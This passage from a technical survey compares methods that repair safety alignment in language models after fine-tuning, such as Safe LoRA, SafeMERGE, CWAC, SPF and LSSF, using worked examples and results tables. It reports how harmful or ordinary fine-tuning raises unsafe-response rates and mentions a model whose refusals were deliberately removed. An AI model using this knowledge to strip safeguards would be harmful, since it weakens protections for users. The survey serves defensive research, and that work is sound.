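*Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) goes further and removes the LoRA updates of selected layers. It selects the layers by comparing each update with its projection, on the grounds that the projection is the closest point to the update within the chosen directions. This is true of an exact projector but not of the faster matrix in Safe LoRA, which can produce a large distance just by shrinking the update. When Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested the method, removing the updates of ten layers lowered the unsafe rate to 52.31% on Llama 3.2 and left it at about 50% on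 Gemma 3.

### Merging the selected matrices

SafeMERGE, the method of Djuhera and colleagues, uses Safe LoRA's similarity test but makes a different repair. They first use LoRA to train a copy of the aligned model on harmful requests with safe answers. Then, wherever the similarity falls below the threshold, they merge the two updates:

merged update = α × task update + (1 − α) × safety update.

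SafeMERGE leaves all other updates alone. If the task update is (1, 1), the safety update is (−0.2, 0.4) and α is 0.8, the merged update is (0.76, 0.88). Safe LoRA's matrix turned the same task update into (0.285, 0.032) in the earlier example, so SafeMERGE preserves much more of what the model has learned in this case.

The safety update is a safety vector, since it is the difference between a safety-trained model and the aligned model. So SafeMERGE is close to applying RESTA with a small coefficient to only some of the matrices. SafeMERGE can also make a model safer than the aligned original. Training on 1,000 safety examples reduced Llama 2's unsafe rate on DirectHarm from 5.0% to 1.3%, and part of this improvement can carry over in the merge. A developer can reuse the safety update for different tasks, as with RESTA's vector.

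Djuhera and colleagues found that thresholds of about 0.65 to 0.75 worked best, with α usually between 0.6 and 0.9. At these settings, SafeMERGE changed 28 of Llama 2's 64 matrices, 29 of Llama 3.1's 64 and 34 of Qwen2's 56. Merging as few as eight matrices made the models considerably safer. In their own comparison, SafeMERGE was generally safer than Safe LoRA at a similar level of accuracy. They chose most settings on the same harmful requests they used for the final results, which can make a method look better than it is. When they repeated the search for one Llama 3.1 model on a fifth of the data and tested on the rest, the best threshold was again about 0.7 and the scores were similar.

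The test that selects the matrices is harder to justify than the merge. Djuhera and colleagues say that SafeMERGE intervenes when an update is at right angles to the safety direction or opposed to it, but the test can't detect opposition because it ignores the sign. A high similarity may not mean much either. If V were a large square matrix of random numbers, an unrelated update would have a similarity of about 1/√2, or 0.71, which is in the middle of the best range of thresholds. Real weight differences aren't random, so the figure for these models may be quite different. It would be easy to calculate using random updates and would give the thresholds a reference point.

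One experiment by Djuhera and colleagues supports the use of cosine similarity. When they instead selected matrices by the distance between the two versions of the update, Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on GSM8K had an unsafe rate of 17.4%, compared with 8.8% with cosine similarity, and its accuracy was 42.1%, compared with 78.5%. The low accuracy is surprising because the original aligned model solved 73.8% of the problems even without fine-tuning, and they don't say which matrices they merged in this version. Selecting the same number of matrices at random would have been a better test of whether cosine similarity identifies the damaged ones.

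### Projecting during training

Safe LoRA, CSULoRA and SafeMERGE all edit an update after training, so if the projection removes something the task needs, the model cannot learn it another way. Projecting at every training step avoids this, because the model can adapt to the task through the remaining directions.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces a method of this kind called CWAC (Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints). It takes the directions from recordings of the aligned model as it refuses harmful prompts, rather than from the chat vector, so a developer needs neither the base model nor an unaligned counterpart.

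The recordings contain the inputs to one weight matrix in each of several middle layers, the matrix that writes the result of the feed-forward part back into the main stream of activations. Peng and colleagues collect these inputs as the columns of a matrix X. For the model to go on refusing in the same way, a weight change ΔW should leave the outputs for these inputs unchanged:

(W + ΔW)X = WX, and therefore ΔW X = 0.

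To find suitable weight changes, the method computes XXᵀ, which shows how strongly the recorded inputs vary in each direction. It keeps only the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below a small threshold, along which the inputs hardly vary, and makes them the columns of a matrix U. Training then replaces each change ΔW with ΔWΠ, where Π = UUᵀ. Π is a true projector, and it differs from the identity as long as it drops at least one direction.

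Suppose a matrix has two inputs and one output, and that harmful prompts always produce the input (3, 0). These prompts don't use the second input, so the projector keeps only the part of a weight change that applies to it. A weight change of (0.4, 0.2) becomes (0, 0.2). The output for a harmful prompt then changes by 0 instead of 1.2. For an ordinary prompt with the input (1, 2), the output changes by 0.4 instead of 0.8, so the model can still learn, but more slowly and in fewer ways.

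The guarantee holds only while the inputs to the protected matrix stay the same. CWAC leaves the other matrices free to change, and if earlier ones do, a harmful prompt may arrive at the protected matrix as (2, 1) instead of (3, 0), and the projected change will then affect the output. Peng and colleagues therefore add a second constraint, on the activations. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, and select 100 features linked to refusal. During fine-tuning, they run harmful prompts through the model and add a penalty to the loss if these features move away from their original values.

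They argue mathematically that neither constraint is enough alone. They derive an upper limit on how far a layer's output can drift, with one term for changed weights and another for changed activations. Controlling only one term leaves the limit loose, but this doesn't prove that the model will become unsafe.

Their experiments separate the effects of the two constraints. They fully fine-tuned four aligned models on movie-review sentiment, news classification and GSM8K, without harmful examples. The table gives unsafe rates averaged over the three tasks, recalculated from the individual results because two of the published averages don't match them.

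| Model | No constraint | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.8% | 19.2% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

Projection alone achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement on every model, and on Mistral it produced a safer model than the full method did. It lowered average accuracy by about two to three points compared with unconstrained training. With the second constraint added, however, the models were more accurate than those trained with neither constraint. This is odd because a further restriction would normally make a task harder to learn, and the paper doesn't explain it.

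CWAC also helped when the data contained harmful examples. When Llama 2 was trained on movie reviews and 5% of the data was harmful, its unsafe rate was 72.7% without constraints and 10.5% with CWAC. When half the data was harmful, the rates were 82.0% and 30.8%. Accuracy on the reviews stayed at about 94% in both cases.

Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile with other work. Peng and colleagues report that Llama 2 solved about 70% of the GSM8K problems after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 27% in Djuhera and colleagues' experiments and 31% in Bhardwaj and colleagues'. The tables also omit the aligned models' unsafe rates before fine-tuning, so readers can't calculate what share of their safety CWAC preserved.

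The projection may be less effective in the experiments because the published algorithm projects the gradient and then takes a plain step, while the experiments use AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately. If the only permitted direction is (1, 2), the projected gradient might be (1, 2), but AdamW's first step would be close to (1, 1), which is partly in the forbidden direction. Projecting the finished step instead of the gradient would solve this. The paper elsewhere describes projecting each weight update, so the code may already do this.

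As Peng and colleagues increased the learning rate to 0.0001, the unsafe rate rose from 35% to 68% with CWAC and from 53% to 80% with ordinary fine-tuning. A correctly applied projection would keep the protected matrices' outputs for the recorded inputs almost unchanged at any moderate step size. The damage at high learning rates therefore probably comes through the matrices that CWAC leaves free, and the penalty on activations wasn't strong enough to prevent it.

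## Whether safety occupies its own directions in the weights

Methods that clean a safety vector or project a fine-tuning update rely on the assumption that some directions in the weights control refusal and little else. *LSSF* keeps the part of a safety vector along such directions, and Safe LoRA keeps the part of a fine-tuning update along the directions of the chat vector. If the assumption is right, a developer can restore refusals with almost no loss of other skills. But if refusal shares its directions with those skills, filtering by direction will keep or remove both together.

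### When added changes do not interfere

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define weight disentanglement, the property that they consider decisive for addition, in terms of a model's outputs. Let θ₀ be the starting weights, τ₁ and τ₂ two weight changes, and α₁ and α₂ their coefficients. The model is disentangled if every input x that belongs to the first task satisfies

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁),

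and the same holds for the second task with the roles swapped. Inputs that belong to neither task must get the same output as at θ₀. In a repair, θ₀ would be the aligned model, τ₁ the fine-tuning update and τ₂ the safety vector. Adding the safety vector would then change the responses to harmful requests and leave every mathematics answer as it was.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and mathematics problems always reach it as (1, 0) and harmful requests as (0, 1). A weight change of (0.3, 0) affects only the mathematics problems, and a change of (0, 0.4) affects only the harmful requests, so the two changes don't interfere. But a harmful request that involves a calculation might arrive as (1, 1), and both changes would then alter its output. The definition excludes such cases by assuming that the tasks share no inputs. Refusal doesn't fit this assumption well, since harmful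 requests can be about any subject.

Weight disentanglement fits chat vectors even less well. When someone makes a harmful request in Basque, both the language training and the alignment have to shape the response, whereas in a disentangled model only one of them would. Disentanglement may therefore explain how a safety vector can leave a model's mathematical ability intact, but not why a chat vector works in a new language.

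Real networks meet the condition only approximately. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how far they fall short by adding a second task's vector and counting how many predictions changed on the first task, then doing the reverse. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, few predictions changed near the starting weights, but many more did when the coefficients rose above 1. This is a reason to keep coefficients modest, and it may be related to the collapse that Valero and colleagues saw in language models at about 1.5 times full strength. Networks with random weights did not meet the condition at all, so the ability to meet it seems to come from pretraining.

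Earlier researchers had suggested that adding weight differences works because fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network behaves almost linearly. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by adding the vectors for eight image-classification tasks to a CLIP model. Average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 71.4% in the ordinary network but only to 57.1% in its linear approximation, so linearity can't be the whole explanation. When they also fine-tuned the linear approximation, accuracy reached 76.5% and the tasks interfered less with each other. EnchTable's linearised training applies the same idea to refusal.

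Other researchers have looked for ways to reduce interference that require fewer resources. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) restricts training to the attention layers. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) adds a penalty during linearised fine-tuning to limit how much a task vector changes the model's behaviour on other tasks, without using data from those tasks.

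### Keeping only part of an update

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (published at ICLR 2026), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether alignment directions are specific to safety. They used five models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned copies of each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems, on 4,000 harmful questions and answers, and on a mixture with 20% harmful data. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K, and harmfulness by having GPT-4o-mini score answers to AdvBench requests from 1 to 5.

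For each weight matrix, researchers took the leading singular vectors of the chat vector as candidate safety directions. They kept only the part of the fine-tuning update along these directions and added it to the aligned model. As controls, they did the same with directions from a random matrix and with randomly chosen singular vectors of the chat vector.

They first projected each update onto the leading alignment directions and calculated how much of its energy (the sum of its squared entries) remained. For both the mathematics and the harmful updates, these directions retained about as much energy as the same number of random directions, so neither kind of fine-tuning was concentrated in the leading alignment directions.

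The effects on behaviour were less consistent. In the table of results for Llama 3.2 1B, the first number in each pair is for the leading alignment directions and the second is for directions from a random matrix.

| Directions kept | Maths data: accuracy | Harmful data: harmfulness | Mixed data: accuracy | Mixed data: harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 13% | 2.80 | 13% | 2.80 |
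| 1% | 14% / 13% | 2.89 / 2.81 | 14% / 13% | 2.84 / 2.84 |
| 25% | 21% / 17% | 3.29 / 3.05 | 20% / 16% | 2.90 / 2.90 |
| 50% | 25% / 22% | 3.51 / 3.34 | 25% / 22% | 3.05 / 3.19 |
| 75% | 30% / 29% | 3.66 / 3.56 | 29% / 28% | 3.36 / 3.19 |
| 99% | 34% / 34% | 3.84 / 3.83 | 33% / 33% | 3.45 / 3.45 |
| Whole update | 36% | 4.07 | 37% | 3.60 |

Keeping a quarter of the directions preserved about 35% of the gain in mathematics when they were alignment directions, and 17% when they were random. It also preserved about 39% of the increase in harmfulness with alignment directions, and 20% with random ones. So changes along the alignment directions had about twice the effect of changes along random ones, whether the training was useful or harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions of a chat vector are those along which the model is easiest to change, not those that make it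 safe.

They also tried the reverse on mixed data, removing the leading alignment directions from the update. They report that accuracy and harmfulness both fell as they removed more directions. Compared with removing random directions, accuracy fell faster and harmfulness fell at a similar rate, so the removal did not selectively remove the harmful part of the update.

The paper's table for mixed data shows the effect of keeping the chosen directions, although the text cites it as evidence about this removal. The table's caption describes keeping them, and the numbers fit. At 1%, the model is close to the aligned model, whereas removing only 1% of the directions would have left it close to the fully fine-tuned one. The mixed-data columns above therefore also show the effect of keeping the directions, and the evidence on removal comes from the paper's plots.

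Those columns are less clear-cut than the paper's summary. With half of the directions, the alignment directions preserved 50% of Llama 3.2's gain in mathematics and 31% of the increase in harmfulness, while random directions preserved 38% and 49%. Safe LoRA needs this kind of selectivity, but it disappeared with 75% of the directions. Qwen2.5 7B didn't show it even with half of the directions. Its accuracy was 75% with either set, and it was more harmful with the alignment directions (1.60 against 1.48).

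Some of the published numbers may also be copying errors. For Llama 2 on mixed data, the harmfulness scores for alignment directions and random-matrix directions are identical at all five sizes. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, one row of accuracies in the main mixed-data table matches the row for pure mathematics data and differs from the appendix. The results for the separate datasets are more reliable and support the main conclusion on all five models.

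Ponkshe and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations on the smaller Qwen models. MMLU scores changed by no more than about a point, so projection had not damaged general ability, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Projecting one layer at a time didn't separate safety from mathematics either, in any of the ten layers they tried.

They also repeated the tests with directions meant to be more specific to safety, obtained by training base models on safe answers. This training did not make the models very safe: Llama 2's harmfulness fell only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's aligned version scored 1.74. Directions from such a model are a weak test of whether good safety training produces separate safety directions. A further check with DPO gave the same pattern, but only on Llama 3.2 1B.

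### Overlap between updates

Even if the leading directions of a chat vector aren't specific to safety, other directions might be. Harmful training and alignment training affect refusals in opposite ways, so if refusal had its own directions, both should change the weights along those directions. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the main directions of the mathematics update, the harmful update and the chat vector.

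For each update, they kept just enough leading singular vectors to cover a chosen share of its energy. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the directions kept for two updates, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² ÷ min(k₁, k₂),

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if one set of directions lies entirely within the span of the other, and 0 if the two sets are at right angles. For example, suppose that one update uses directions 1 and 2 of a 4,096-dimensional space and another uses directions 1 and 3. Their overlap is 0.5, while two random pairs of directions would have an average overlap of 2/4,096, or about 0.0005.

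All three pairs overlapped more than expected by chance. The mathematics and harmful updates generally overlapped the most, and the harmful update and the chat vector were never the pair with the most overlap in any layer of any model. With the safety-trained base models, the mathematics update overlapped more with the safety update than the harmful update did.

The safety vector that RESTA adds is essentially a harmful update with its sign reversed. The overlap measure ignores signs, so the result means that such a vector overlaps more with a mathematics update than with the chat vector. That may be one reason why adding a safety vector removed so much newly learned skill in Djuhera and colleagues' tests. The result also suggests that harmful training doesn't simply reverse the main changes made by alignment.

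Part of the overlap could come from similar training, whatever the data. The mathematics and harmful updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, whereas the chat vector came from a company's much longer alignment process. Comparing two harmful updates made from different datasets would show how much overlap to expect when the effect on safety is the same.

Ponkshe and colleagues ran a similar comparison on activations, using 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of mathematics and two of harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics set. But this overlap is an average over many directions, so it can hide one important difference. Two sets of 100 directions that share 99 of them have an overlap of 0.99, even if the remaining direction perfectly separates harmful prompts from harmless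 ones. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) proves that a simple linear test can detect harmful intent if there is a direction along which harmful intent shifts the activations by more than twice the largest possible noise and everything unrelated to safety stays constant. Other researchers have found directions in activations that strongly control refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that these directions work within a particular model, but not that they form a stable subspace that affects only safety.

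### Consequences for vectors and projections

These experiments are evidence against selective linear filtering, in which a developer keeps or removes fixed directions of the chat vector to affect mainly safety. Safe LoRA's good result on Llama 2's summarisation task may not contradict them, because the method changed only a few matrices there and may have nearly deleted their updates. Choosing which matrices to repair can work even if no direction within them is specific to safety.

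Adding a whole safety vector doesn't require separate directions either. The vector only has to change responses to harmful requests much more than it changes other responses. In the layer with two inputs and one output, the mathematics change was (0.3, 0) and the safety change was (0, 0.4). Ponkshe and colleagues' formulas use the singular vectors on the output side of each matrix. Both changes affect the only output, so their overlap would be 1, the maximum, and projecting onto output directions couldn't separate them. But each change acts on a different input, so updates can overlap strongly and still have perfect weight disentanglement.

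A method that selects directions on the input side could separate the two changes in this example. CSULoRA uses both sides, and the activation-based constraints in CWAC use the input side, so the experiments don't test these methods fully. The experiments also don't cover nonlinear methods or methods that respond differently to different prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues describe their study as limited to linear subspaces, and they trained only one useful skill, mathematics.

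### Whether different datasets find the same weights

If safety had a fixed place in the weights, methods for locating it should find the same place whichever harmful questions they use. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* with four published methods for finding "safety regions". These methods select individual weights, whole rows or columns of weight matrices, entries in LoRA matrices, or consecutive layers. They ran each method on ten sets of harmful questions and measured the overlap by dividing the number of components selected in all ten runs by the number selected in at least one.

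They couldn't reproduce the method that selects layers. For the other three, the ratio was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, but it was 0.01 in one case for Mistral 7B. It fell further when they excluded components that were also important for ordinary instructions, for example from 0.62 to 0.16 on Llama 2 with the method that selects rows and columns. They conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region and that safety and general ability are entangled.

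But the measure is very strict with ten datasets. Suppose each run selects 100 weights, of which 80 are the same every time and 20 appear in no other run. All ten runs share 80 weights, and together they select 80 + 10 × 20 = 280, so the ratio is only 0.29. The runs with lower scores could therefore still have many selected weights in common. One of the ten datasets also came from a different source, and including it accounted for much of the disagreement in one test. Li and colleagues say their results concern the consistency of the methods and don't refute the methods' reported benefits. The results give anyone cleaning a safety vector a reason to check the selected weights against a second set of harmful questions.

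### Low-rank safety gradients

Some of the best evidence for a compact safety component comes from gradients. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients from training three aligned models on refusals, mathematics and code. The ten largest singular values accounted for 85% to 90% of the energy of the safety gradients, but only 32% to 48% for mathematics and code. The safety gradient also often pointed against the mathematics and code gradients, even when the task data was harmless.

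A low-rank gradient does not by itself show that safety has its own directions in the weights. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each token, so its rank can't exceed the number of tokens. Refusals are short and similar to one another, and training on any short stock phrase might also produce a low-rank gradient. The directions in the safety gradient could also be important for other tasks.

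SPF, the method Zhang and colleagues built on this finding, is more persuasive. At every training step, it computes the task gradient and a safety gradient from a single refusal. It removes the part of the task gradient along the leading safety directions only when the two gradients conflict, and about ten directions are enough. The unsafe rates below are for HEx-PHI requests.

| Model and task | Unsafe: original | Fine-tuned | With SPF | Task score: original | Fine-tuned | With SPF |
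|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 76.7 | 84.9 | 84.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 1.5% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 26.4 | 98.3 | 98.0 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 23.6% | 29.4% | 1.8% | 28.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Mistral 7B, code | 23.6% | 34.5% | 4.2% | 12.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on 100 harmful examples, its unsafe rate was 95.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.9% with SPF, which removes a few directions at each step. This large a difference is hard to explain if a model can learn harmful behavior equally well along any direction. The task scores are weaker evidence of separation, since removing ten random directions out of thousands would probably not affect them much either.

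Fine-tuning with SPF made Mistral much safer than it was before. This may be because SPF removes changes that oppose refusal but keeps those that happen to strengthen it. Over many steps, this could make the model increasingly likely to refuse, so over-refusal is an obvious thing to test. The mathematical guarantee that task training still converges is less convincing than the experiments, because it assumes that the safety directions are random and unrelated to the task gradient, while SPF was designed because the two often conflict.

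These results don't necessarily contradict those of Ponkshe and colleagues. SPF takes its directions from a refusal and recomputes them as the weights change. Ponkshe and colleagues took fixed directions from a chat vector, which also contains instruction-following, style and everything else the model learned during alignment. A few directions may control refusal at each point in training without forming a fixed subspace that can be found by subtracting one finished model's weights from another's.

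### Changing the coordinates

Another reply to Ponkshe and colleagues is that researchers may have been looking for safety in the wrong coordinates. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that safety directions are easier to identify among the features of a sparse autoencoder than in the original activations. Its proof shows that the error can become arbitrarily small with such features but not without them. But the proof assumes that a fixed set of features distinguishes safe from harmful answers, so it can't show that such a set exists.

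In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) accept that safety is spread widely over the original weights, and they test a change of coordinates. Their method, WSR-Tune, records the inputs to each weight matrix while the model processes harmful requests and refusals, and finds the directions in which these inputs vary. It then rewrites the matrix in terms of those directions, freezes the 10% of the new coefficients that matter most for refusal, and trains the rest.

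Freezing a coefficient does not freeze the individual weights. If one of the new directions combines two inputs equally, freezing its coefficient fixes only the sum of the two corresponding weights, so they may change from (0.4, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.1). The output for the input (1, 1) remains 0.6, while the output for (1, 0) rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The method works on the input side of the matrix, which Ponkshe and colleagues' projections leave out.

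The change of coordinates helped more on one model than on another. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on GSM8K and tested it with direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an average unsafe rate of 20.8%, measured by keyword search, and a GSM8K accuracy of 41.2%. Freezing the most important weights in the original coordinates gave 9.2% and 40.4%, and WSR-Tune gave 6.9% and 39.0%. Most of the safety improvement came from choosing what to freeze, and the new coordinates added a little more while slightly reducing accuracy. The new coordinates made a much larger difference on a separately safety-tuned Llama 2 7B, where freezing 10% of the original weights gave an unsafe rate of 34.0%, compared with 14.7% for WSR-Tune.

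Kim and colleagues also measured how selective the frozen part was, using safety and mathematics examples that they had not used to choose it. In the original coordinates, it covered 32.1% of the activation energy for safety examples and 28.7% for mathematics, a ratio of 1.12. In the new coordinates, which were built around refusals, it covered 53.0% and 35.9%, a ratio of 1.48. They do not claim complete separation, and protecting the model's safety still restricted more than a third of the activation energy it used for mathematics.

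## Side-by-side tests of refusal restored and capability lost

Developers want a repair that restores the most refusals with the least loss of skill. Results from different papers can't show which method does this best, because each team fine-tunes its own models and chooses its own harmful requests and judges. Studies that applied several methods to the same fine-tuned models provide better evidence. Djuhera and colleagues, *LSSF*, Wu and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues all did this, but each team was also testing its own method.

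### Two simple alternatives

A complicated repair is only worth using if it beats something simple. One simple option is to shrink the fine-tuning update towards zero:

repaired model = aligned model + s × (fine-tuned model − aligned model),

where s is between 0 and 1. If the aligned weights are (1.2, 1.7) and the fine-tuned weights are (1.44, 1.92), an s of 0.5 gives (1.32, 1.81). At 0, the model regains all its lost safety and loses everything it learned. Since anyone can lower the unsafe rate this way, a low unsafe rate doesn't show that a method has found the harmful part of an update. The method also has to keep more of the new skill than shrinking does at the same unsafe rate.

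The other option is to mix safety examples, which pair harmful requests with safe answers, into the fine-tuning data. This can't repair a model that someone else has already trained, but it takes little effort for developers who do their own fine-tuning. For them, a repair is worth using only if it gives fewer unsafe answers than mixing does at the same task score.

Djuhera and colleagues tested both options, although they present the first as a variant of RESTA. That variant merges the fine-tuned model with the original aligned model, which gets a weight of 0.5. Their printed formula adds half of the aligned weights to all of the fine-tuned weights. This would make every weight about 1.5 times as large as it should be, so they presumably took an average. Any weighted average of the two models equals the aligned model plus a fraction of the fine-tuning update.

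The table averages the individual results of eight models fine-tuned on GSM8K or PubMedQA and 12 fine-tuned on telecommunications questions. The unsafe rates are for DirectHarm, and "skill kept" is the share of the accuracy gained in fine-tuning that remains.

| Method | Unsafe, maths and biomedical | Skill kept | Unsafe, telecom | Skill kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original aligned model | 12.2% | 0% | 12.2% | 0% |
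| Fine-tuning alone | 23.2% | 100% | 23.8% | 100% |
| Mixing in safety examples | 12.0% | 100% | 11.7% | 97% |
| Shrinking the update | 14.1% | 65% | 13.6% | 62% |
| RESTA | 13.4% | 17% | 13.6% | 18% |
| Safe LoRA | 16.4% | 107% | 14.6% | 90% |
| SafeMERGE | 8.9% | 107% | 9.5% | 99% |

Shrinking the update reversed more than 80% of the damage to safety and kept nearly two-thirds of the new skill, which makes it a strong baseline. RESTA, which adds a safety vector, had the same unsafe rate as shrinking on the telecom tasks but kept only 18% of the skill, so it was clearly worse in these tests.

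Safe LoRA kept far more skill than shrinking did, though its unsafe rate was one to two points higher. Milder shrinking would also keep more skill, but assuming a straight line between the fine-tuned and shrunken telecom models, it would keep only about two-thirds of the skill at Safe LoRA's unsafe rate. Changing only some of the matrices therefore seems to help, whether or not the similarity test is the best way to choose them.

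Mixing safety examples into the training data produced safer models on average than every repair except SafeMERGE, and it barely reduced accuracy. Djuhera and colleagues added just ten safety examples to TSpecLLM, one of the telecom datasets. The average unsafe rate across four models fell from 19.9% to 11.6%, and accuracy fell by less than a point.

SafeMERGE did better still. It trains a separate model on safety examples, which Djuhera and colleagues took from the same collection for both methods, so the comparison suggests that training on these examples separately and then merging works better than mixing them in. But on the maths and biomedical tasks, all eight models were still getting safer as the number of mixed-in examples rose to 2,500, the largest number tried, so more examples might have narrowed the gap. Small numbers of examples were less reliable. With 100, Llama 2 fine-tuned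 on PubMedQA had an unsafe rate of 26.0%, about twice the 12.5% it had with none.

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) also tested shrinking updates, adding them to aligned models at five strengths from 0.2 to 1. One update came from a model whose refusals had been deliberately removed. As its strength increased, the unsafe rate rose steadily from 20% to 61% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 17% to 54% on Llama 3.1 8B, so weakening such an update does restore refusals. A harmless mathematics update did not raise the unsafe rate of either model at any strength. On Mistral 7B, which started with an unsafe rate of 48%, both updates raised it to between 51% and 65%.

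### Results for individual models

Results differ widely between models, so the next table lists them individually instead of averaging them. It includes some RESTA results from earlier sections. The unsafe rates for *LSSF* are 100% minus its refusal rates on AdvBench. For Wu and colleagues' results, the share of safety recovered is measured relative to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had an unsafe rate of 3.0%. A negative share means the method made the model less safe.

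| Method | Unsafe: fine-tuned | With method | Recovered | Task score: fine-tuned | With method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K, tested by* Djuhera and colleagues | | | | | |
| Mixing | 28.3% | 12.5% | 93% | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| Shrinking | 28.3% | 13.5% | 87% | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| RESTA | 28.3% | 11.9% | 96% | 78.2 | 74.2 |
| Safe LoRA | 28.3% | 15.1% | 78% | 78.2 | 77.9 |
| SafeMERGE | 28.3% | 8.8% | 115% | 78.2 | 78.5 |
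| *Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K, tested by* Djuhera and colleagues | | | | | |
| Mixing | 22.1% | 12.5% | 122% | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| Shrinking | 22.1% | 17.7% | 56% | 77.0 | 65.7 |
| RESTA | 22.1% | 18.3% | 48% | 77.0 | 56.3 |
| Safe LoRA | 22.1% | 19.4% | 34% | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| SafeMERGE | 22.1% | 10.1% | 152% | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| *Llama 3.1 8B, Yahoo Answers, tested in* *LSSF* | | | | | |
| Mixing | 96% | 13% | 100% | 63 | 64 |
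| Lisa | 96% | 11% | 102% | 63 | 45 |
| RESTA | 96% | 67% | 35% | 63 | 25 |
| LSSF | 96% | 0% | 116% | 63 | 64 |
| *Llama 3 8B, code, tested by* Wu and colleagues | | | | | |
| Safe LoRA | 80.2% | 4.8% | 98% | 67.4 | 53.7 |
| RESTA | 80.2% | 2.0% | 101% | 67.4 | 61.6 |
| EnchTable, feed-forward layers | 80.2% | 1.9% | 101% | 67.4 | 64.4 |
| *Llama 3 8B, mathematics, tested by* Wu and colleagues | | | | | |
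| Safe LoRA | 47.1% | 57.6% | −24% | 59.7 | 3.0 |
| RESTA | 47.1% | 4.2% | 97% | 59.7 | 44.3 |
| *Llama 3 8B, medicine, tested by* Wu and colleagues | | | | | |
| Safe LoRA | 8.3% | 4.8% | 66% | 73.7 | 56.9 |
| RESTA | 8.3% | 23.3% | −283% | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| EnchTable, feed-forward layers | 8.3% | 0.2% | 153% | 73.7 | 73.8 |

On Qwen2.5, shrinking lost half of the accuracy gained in fine-tuning and recovered only 56% of the safety, far less than on Llama 3.1. Mixing and SafeMERGE both made Qwen2.5 safer than the original aligned model. Qwen2.5 is therefore a good test for repairs meant to be selective, and Safe LoRA and RESTA both did much worse than mixing on it.

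When Wu and colleagues used Safe LoRA to repair a published mathematics model, it became less safe and could hardly solve any problems. The model had been trained on ten million examples, so its weight changes were probably much larger than the LoRA updates for which Hsu and colleagues designed the method.

RESTA was not the only method that made the medical model less safe. A general-purpose merging method called TSVM raised its unsafe rate to 23.9%. TSVM had produced unsafe rates of only 1.4% on the code model and 0.1% on the mathematics model. EnchTable was the only method here that made the medical model much safer without reducing its task score. (A summary table in the paper's introduction gives EnchTable the same unsafe rates as RESTA on mathematics and medicine. The full results are far lower, so this is probably a copying error.)

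Wu and colleagues compared EnchTable with six weight-editing methods, but plain shrinking was not one of them, nor was it a baseline in *LSSF*. Their results therefore can't show whether EnchTable or LSSF would beat plain shrinking.

### When the fine-tuning data contains harmful examples

Mixing looks excellent in the *LSSF* rows of the table, but this depends on the test. On CATQA, the same Llama 3.1 model refused only 15% of harmful questions with mixing and 12% without it. Across the paper's six fine-tuned models, mixing raised the average refusal rate from 12% to 90% on AdvBench but only from 14% to 21% on CATQA. LSSF averaged 98% on CATQA, and RESTA averaged 83%.

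The *LSSF* experiments were a harder test of mixing in safety data than those of Djuhera and colleagues. The fine-tuning data included harmful questions with harmful answers, and 500 safety examples did not outweigh them. A repair applied after fine-tuning has an advantage here, because no harmful training follows that could undo it.

The comparison also favours LSSF because its safety vector came from the same collection as the harmful training data, while the safety examples used for mixing did not. Closer examples might have helped on CATQA. Lisa is a training method that alternates between safety data and the task and limits how far the weights can move. Models trained with it refused 89% to 98% of the CATQA questions, but it reduced Llama 3.1's accuracy on Yahoo Answers from 63% to 45%.

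### Whether fine-tuning taught the model anything

Kim and colleagues ran several methods on six models, which they fine-tuned on GSM8K or on MATH competition problems. The table shows averages for five of the methods. They calculated the unsafe rates by keyword search, pooling responses to direct harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak. SafeDelta chooses which weight changes to keep after fine-tuning and then corrects for any remaining loss of safety.

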